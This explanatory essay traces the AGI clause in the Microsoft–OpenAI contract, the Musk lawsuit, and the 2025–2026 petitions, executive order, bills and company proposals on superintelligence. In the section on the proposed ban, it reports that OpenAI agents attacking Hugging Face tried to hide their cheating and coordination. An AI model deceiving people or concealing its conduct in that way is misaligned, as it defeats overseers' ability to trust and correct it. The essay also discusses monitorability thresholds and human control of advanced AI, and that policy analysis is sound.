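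The drug example is closer to the AGI panel because drug approval also depends on expert judgment. But the drug agency has established procedures and decades of earlier decisions, so both sides know roughly what evidence it will require. The AGI panel would have had no precedent. It would have had to decide, for instance, whether "most economically valuable work" meant most jobs or most wages, and billions of dollars could have depended on the answer.

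### An illustration of the stakes

The revenue share was 20%, The Information reported. On the $4 billion of revenue that OpenAI projected for 2024, that comes to $800 million. As OpenAI grew, both the share and the right to end it became more valuable.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose OpenAI earns $30 billion in each of the four years from 2027 to 2030 and owes Microsoft 20% of all of it. Microsoft's share is $6 billion a year, or $24 billion in total. Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI at the end of 2028 would have had one of two results:

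| What happens at the end of 2028 | Microsoft's share, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI declares AGI and the panel rejects the claim | $24 billion |
| OpenAI declares AGI and the panel verifies it | $12 billion |

For OpenAI, $12 billion would therefore have depended on the panel's decision. The example ignores the timing of payments, which the October terms spread over a longer period. OpenAI would also have been free to offer its API on other companies' clouds.

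The real sums are harder to work out. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) takes its figure from Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026. That figure covers all of Microsoft's commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share and OpenAI's purchases of computing power. In October 2025, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Nothing in the published terms would have cancelled those purchases at AGI.

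Jurors in Musk's case heard a much lower figure from Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft. In recorded testimony, he put total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion, Quartz reports. He may have been describing an earlier period or counting fewer kinds of payment.

### The amendment of April 2026

On 27 February 2026 the companies issued a joint statement that, as Willison quotes it, included the line "AGI definition and processes are unchanged." Two months later they agreed to remove the AGI clause.

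The immediate cause was a dispute about selling through Amazon. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI planned to offer its products on Amazon's cloud, and that Microsoft thought this might violate their contract. Microsoft was considering legal action, according to a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over several weeks.

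The summary that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April does not mention AGI, but it says that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and a person familiar with Microsoft's position confirmed this to the Financial Times.

| | Before October 2025, as reported | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
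|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI? | OpenAI alone | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody, since nothing depends on it |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | End at AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Ends at AGI | Ends at AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Unclear | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | OpenAI is winding down the transfers |
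| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue; link to AGI unclear | Until verified AGI | Same percentage through 2030, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Barred | Allowed, with a limit if it uses OpenAI's technology | The summary mentions no limit |

(The Financial Times article has Microsoft keeping a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but both companies give 2032 as the last year.)

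Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI its 20% share of revenue from Azure sales of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's products will still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.

"We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," the person familiar with Microsoft's position said. To estimate roughly what that certainty is worth, suppose in the earlier illustration that the cap, which the companies have not disclosed, works out at $5 billion a year. Microsoft would then receive $20 billion from 2027 to 2030, whatever happens with AGI. Under the October terms, it would have received $24 billion if OpenAI never declared AGI, and $12 billion if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2028. If those were the only two possibilities, the capped deal would pay more on average once the chance of verification was above one in three. With a higher cap, a much lower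 chance would be enough.

This leaves out the years after 2030. The October summary gave no end date for the revenue share except verified AGI, so Microsoft may have given up later payments as well. An executive who thought AGI was decades away would have seen losing those payments as a real cost.

### AGI in Musk's lawsuit

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the amendment on the day Musk's case came to trial. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting them.

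Musk's first complaint, filed in a California state court in February 2024, relied directly on the AGI clause. He claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore not covered by Microsoft's licence, and he asked the court to say so. Microsoft's *Sparks* paper gave this claim some support by calling GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI. But GPT-4 mostly answered questions when asked, so it is hard to see how it could have met a definition that began with "highly autonomous". Musk withdrew the complaint that June, before any court had ruled on the claim, and sued again in federal court in August.

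By the time of the trial, AGI mattered mainly because OpenAI's mission names it. The Information reported that AGI was therefore central to Musk's claims, although the court hardly discussed it directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn’t a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. She said, "The question here is whether there was a breach of charitable trust."

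On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for about 90 minutes, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). They found that he had known about the conduct in question as early as 2021, and he had three years to sue. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. The claim against Microsoft also failed (Fortune, 2026).

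Musk said he would appeal, and complained in a post quoted in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits of the case". The verdict was indeed based on timing, so it did not settle what AGI means, whether any OpenAI model had reached it, or whether OpenAI had kept its promises about it. The trial's main contribution to the subject was the 2019 contract.

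### Who escaped what

The removal of AGI from the contract counts against the explanation that OpenAI dropped the term to escape obligations. The clause mostly bound Microsoft, which had agreed to lose rights when OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI also gave up a power it might have used, since a successful declaration of AGI under the October terms would have ended its payments to Microsoft. It is now committed to making those payments through 2030, even if it builds something far beyond AGI.

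In return, the amendment let OpenAI sell through other clouds, as a verified declaration of AGI would have done. The Financial Times expected this to clear the way for a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. OpenAI also got a cap on its payments and could keep more of its research methods to itself. Microsoft kept the income that AGI would have ended.

Altman's public doubts about the term "AGI" could have helped or hurt OpenAI in its bargaining with Microsoft. While OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI, the term's vagueness strengthened its position, because Microsoft could not be sure that any given model fell short. But Microsoft might have challenged a declaration of AGI in court, where its lawyers could have quoted Altman calling AGI "a weakly defined term". After October 2025 the doubts were more clearly a handicap, because OpenAI would have had to convince a panel that its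 model was AGI, a term Altman had described as not super-useful.

Microsoft had its own reasons to play down claims of AGI. When its CEO, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in early 2025, OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft had the most to lose if it did. Nadella may still have meant what he said.

There is no public evidence that either side used such remarks in the negotiations. Both deals can be explained without any change in how people talked about AGI, because OpenAI's year-end deadline in 2025 and its plans with Amazon in 2026 gave each company something concrete to trade.

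The contract is also a poor explanation for Altman's choice of words, because he used "AGI" publicly before April 2026, when he had the most legal reason to avoid it. In February 2025 he wrote a whole post about AGI, with a footnote to keep it out of the contract. That December he said on a podcast that "we built AGIs", when a formal declaration of AGI would still have gone to the panel. There is no sign that OpenAI or Microsoft treated the remark as a formal declaration. The removal of the clause may help explain OpenAI's later boldness, since by September 2026 it could advertise an "AGI era" without starting a dispute over Microsoft's rights.

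The public also had an interest in the clause. The 2019 terms excluded AGI from Microsoft's commercial licence and left it under the control of OpenAI, whose stated duty was to humanity. Six months before the clause itself was removed, the October 2025 agreement ended this exclusion by giving Microsoft rights to models built after AGI. The companies made those rights subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" but did not publish what the guardrails were.

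## What laws, orders and pledges now attach to superintelligence

After April 2026, Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. But by then "superintelligence" was spreading from company names and essays into politics, and it now appears in a petition, a presidential order, a bill in Congress and several pledges by developers. If companies changed their vocabulary to escape obligations, fewer obligations should attach to "superintelligence" than did to "AGI".

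So far, very few laws, orders or pledges apply to superintelligence. The order legally binds only federal agencies, and it mainly governs how they write. The bill would send people to prison for building superintelligence, but it has not become law.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Max Tegmark leads, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as a signatory. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of the release. The Center for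 AI Safety later put the total at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

The Statement's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is about as demanding as Nick Bostrom's definition. The preamble presents superintelligence as the "stated goal" of many leading AI companies, so the campaigners could point to the developers' own words. A company that said it was building AGI might have replied that the Statement did not concern it. Sam Altman would have found that hard to argue, because four months earlier he had called OpenAI a superintelligence research company.

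The definition is hard to use as a rule, though, because a developer may not learn that a system outperforms everyone at nearly everything until after building it, when a ban on development has already failed. A workable ban needs an earlier sign, such as the amount of computing power used in training or the appearance of particular dangerous abilities. The Statement leaves the choice of sign to legislators.

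The institute published polling with the Statement, and Greg Colbourn quotes the main results in a comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, and 64% wanted no superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe. The first figure suggests that developers were a long way from the public support the Statement requires. The second is weaker evidence for a ban, because most people would also want proof of safety before anyone sold a new kind of aeroplane, but many would still oppose a law against designing one.

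The Statement did not stop Microsoft from announcing its superintelligence team fifteen days later, but politicians had started to use it by the spring. In March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. The bill quotes the Statement's call for a prohibition as one of its reasons.

### A spam filter under the executive order

Trump adopted the same word for nearly the opposite purpose. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A week later, on 29 September, he signed the order that the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead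 of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The Hindustan Times describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The order justifies the new name on the grounds that "today's frontier systems" do far more than imitate parts of human intelligence. For now, though, it defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already covers as "artificial intelligence". That section covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It sets no minimum level of ability, so the order's definition is not limited to frontier systems.

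This is broad enough to cover a simple spam filter. Suppose its designer gives it 1,000 junk emails and 1,000 ordinary ones, and it counts the words in each group. "Lottery" appears in 200 of the junk emails and 2 of the ordinary ones. If junk and ordinary mail are equally common, a new email containing "lottery" has a 200 in 202 chance of being junk, or about 99%. The filter moves any email with a probability above 95% to the junk folder.

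This program has an objective that a person chose, makes a prediction, and acts on it by changing what appears in someone's inbox, which is a virtual environment. So it fits the statutory definition of AI fairly comfortably, and under the order an agency that describes it in a report should call it Super Intelligence. It cannot write a sentence or play noughts and crosses, and programmers were building filters like it more than twenty years ago.

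MeriTalk reports that the White House also used the new term for a less extreme case, America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. These models are capable, but tasks such as explaining how to renew a passport don't require a system that outperforms every human.

The order does not change developers' rights or duties, or existing regulations and contracts, and it does not apply to the wording of statutes. The same system will therefore be called "AI" in a law and "SI" in an agency's report on complying with that law.

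The order also set a later step that could matter more, giving the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact. He must also assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI and which other laws would need amending. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable systems and substituted it throughout federal law, neither the spam filter nor a crude program that ranks job applicants would count any longer. Any duty that applied to the ranking program only because it was AI would disappear. This is the clearest way the renaming could free somebody from an obligation, though it would mostly benefit the makers of simple systems, not frontier developers.

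No proposed definition had appeared in press coverage by the start of December. The adviser may still have met the deadline, since the order requires him only to send his proposal to the president.

### The regulator, the task force and the accord

On the day of that deadline, Trump announced on social media that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times carried the remark in a Bloomberg story, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Trump was criticising a Fox News presenter for saying "artificial intelligence", and wrote that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, "likes ACCURACY in language". Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* adds that Trump gave no timeline and did not explain how the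 requirement would apply to listed companies.

The Tamil newspaper Maalaimalar notes in *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?* that the September order does not bind the SEC, an independent regulator, and that the commission had neither proposed a rule nor issued a statement. According to The Straits Times, the SEC has some authority to define terms and to tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors, and its staff could issue guidance and question companies whose filings still say "AI". The newspaper adds that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with an analysis of costs and benefits, and that companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

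The SEC would have difficulty arguing that the term "super intelligence" is accurate. Under the order's definition, a company that sold only spam filters would have to tell its shareholders that it sold super intelligence. An investor who knew the word from Bostrom, or from Safe Superintelligence's pitch, would badly misunderstand the business.

The administration has also used the term for an organisation and a pledge. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a force that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. The force was announced on 4 October and has 120 days to report, so its deadline is the beginning of February 2027.

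The pledge is an accord with AI companies that the White House unveiled alongside the order. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord has "super intelligence" in its title, but the signatories did not agree to use the term, according to the Free Press Journal. The Associated Press describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. These could improve safety if companies keep to them, but the accord is voluntary. The commitments concern how companies run themselves today, and they apply whether or not anyone has built, or is about to build, a superintelligence.

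### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026, six days before Trump signed his order.

Sanders and Casar had changed their definition of superintelligence over the previous three weeks. Their 3 September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applied the term to AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In 2025, Google DeepMind had defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The first version of the ban would therefore have prohibited, as superintelligence, what DeepMind calls AGI.

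The release that accompanied the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher standard by requiring the system to exceed, not just match, human performance "across most domains". This is still far below the Statement's standard, because a system could beat people by a small margin in most domains and remain worse than them in many others.

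The differences are easier to see with four imaginary systems:

| Definition | The spam filter | Matches people at most cognitive tasks | Somewhat better than people in most domains | Far better than everyone at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Executive order, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
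| The bill as its sponsors described it, 23 September 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter would probably fall in the third column of examples, since outperforming people at most economically valuable work would normally mean exceeding them in most domains of thought. Amodei's "powerful AI" probably would too. A developer could not avoid the ban by returning to an older name or choosing a plainer one, because the ban depends on the system's ability.

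Under another criterion in the bill, not shown in the table, AI also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that could only design and spread an unstoppable virus might qualify, although it would not be a general intelligence. This criterion makes sense if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, but it broadens the term in a different way from Trump's order.

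Sanders and Casar's bill also addresses the problem that a superintelligence might be recognisable only once it exists. According to Roll Call, it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Current systems may already have some of these characteristics. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination when they attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If that counts as deceiving humans, the bill could apply to models that are nowhere near superintelligence.

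A threshold for computing power would be easier to apply, but the sponsors' release does not mention one. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, does have one. According to CongressDocket, it covers "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens it learns from. By that estimate, a model with one trillion parameters would be covered if it were trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but not if it were trained on 15 trillion, which takes about 9 × 10^25.

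A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, without having to define intelligence. However, this number doesn't measure a model's ability, and better methods may later produce a more dangerous model with fewer operations. S. 2938 uses the number to decide which developers must submit to government evaluation, not to define superintelligence. According to Congress.wiki, the bill's penalty is a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

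The penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill are much heavier. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Casar said this would not pause all AI. After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before starting and get its approval before releasing a system.

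With penalties like these, the definition needs to be clear, but like many definitions of AGI, it leaves open which humans a system must exceed. A research manager who starts a training run might be committing a crime if the standard is the average adult, but not if it is the best specialist.

Some employees at AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly and said that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".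 Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to the United States pausing without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

The November midterms improved the bill's chances but did not make it likely to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Trump could also veto a ban, and overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, which is far from certain, it would need many Republican votes. Unpassed bills expire when the old Congress ends in early January, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

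Other Democrats are working on narrower legislation. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These duties would depend on what a company does, so an auditor could check whether they applied without deciding whether any model was superintelligent.

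### What companies did with the word

Companies could adopt Trump's term without accepting any of these duties. Zuckerberg and Musk used it on that autumn's earnings calls, but the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet did not, according to a CNBC report cited by Tom's Guide. Musk also corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, according to The Straits Times.

Jensen Huang used the official sense of the word in October, when Nvidia committed $1 billion over five years to US scientific research. He said the company was "putting advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America’s scientists", according to Asianet Newsable's *MAG 7 Voices*. Because he was describing an investment under way, the claim would be false in Bostrom's sense, but it is true in the order's sense, which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

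Zuckerberg's usage is harder to interpret, because Meta had its own meaning for the word before Trump's order. In the week of its results, Meta was raising about $35 billion by selling stock, and Zuckerberg said that "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone", as Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports. Muse is Meta's family of AI models. An investor could take this as a description of a product on sale, a distant ambition or a courtesy to the president. The order adds to the ambiguity, because a company can now cite an official definition that its current products meet.

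### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026

OpenAI was using "superintelligence" in its older sense when Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for standards that developers would share. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

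Altman and Brockman's reason for the limits is new for OpenAI. In November 2025 the company wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", as Das (2025) reports in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. A year later, Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their proposal also covers building such systems, not just deploying them. A laboratory could satisfy the 2025 statement by keeping a superintelligence on its own computers, but under the 2026 proposal it might not be allowed to train one.

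To set the thresholds, OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then:

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the correct words of a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. (Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.)

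OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". It is useful because it is a single number that anyone with the right access can compute. But two companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same passages and allow for differences in how their models divide text into tokens, and a model that had seen the passages in training would score better than it should. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model can do with tools over several days. It can't be converted into a limit relative to people either, since a model that predicts text twice as well as a person is not twice as intelligent. OpenAI's other evaluations, which it has not named, would have to provide that comparison.

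OpenAI's proposed test for the first threshold is whether developers can still monitor a model's behaviour reliably, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published eight days earlier. He wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold.

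OpenAI commits itself to less than it asks of the industry. It has decided to publish its perplexity progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive. It also says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future, and it asks every other frontier developer to make the same commitment. But it does not say at what level it would stop, when that level would be agreed or who outside the company would judge whether control is at risk. It also does not promise to observe a threshold if its competitors refuse to.

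The new proposal relies on developers agreeing among themselves. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that it was "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot. OpenAI had been more specific about enforcement in 2023, when it suggested tracking computing power and energy use and creating an international authority with inspection powers.

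A shared limit would hurt the leading company most, because the others could catch up while it waited. OpenAI's proposal is therefore a real sacrifice if the company expects to lead, but would protect it if it expects to fall behind. Altman's remark that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" doesn't show which he expected.

The 2025 Statement would bar anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. OpenAI's proposal would let work continue until it reached a threshold that developers have yet to set, because OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". On the same day, Dario Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI systems, according to Republic World. Such a law would apply to developers that had signed no pledge, and to models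 well short of superintelligence.
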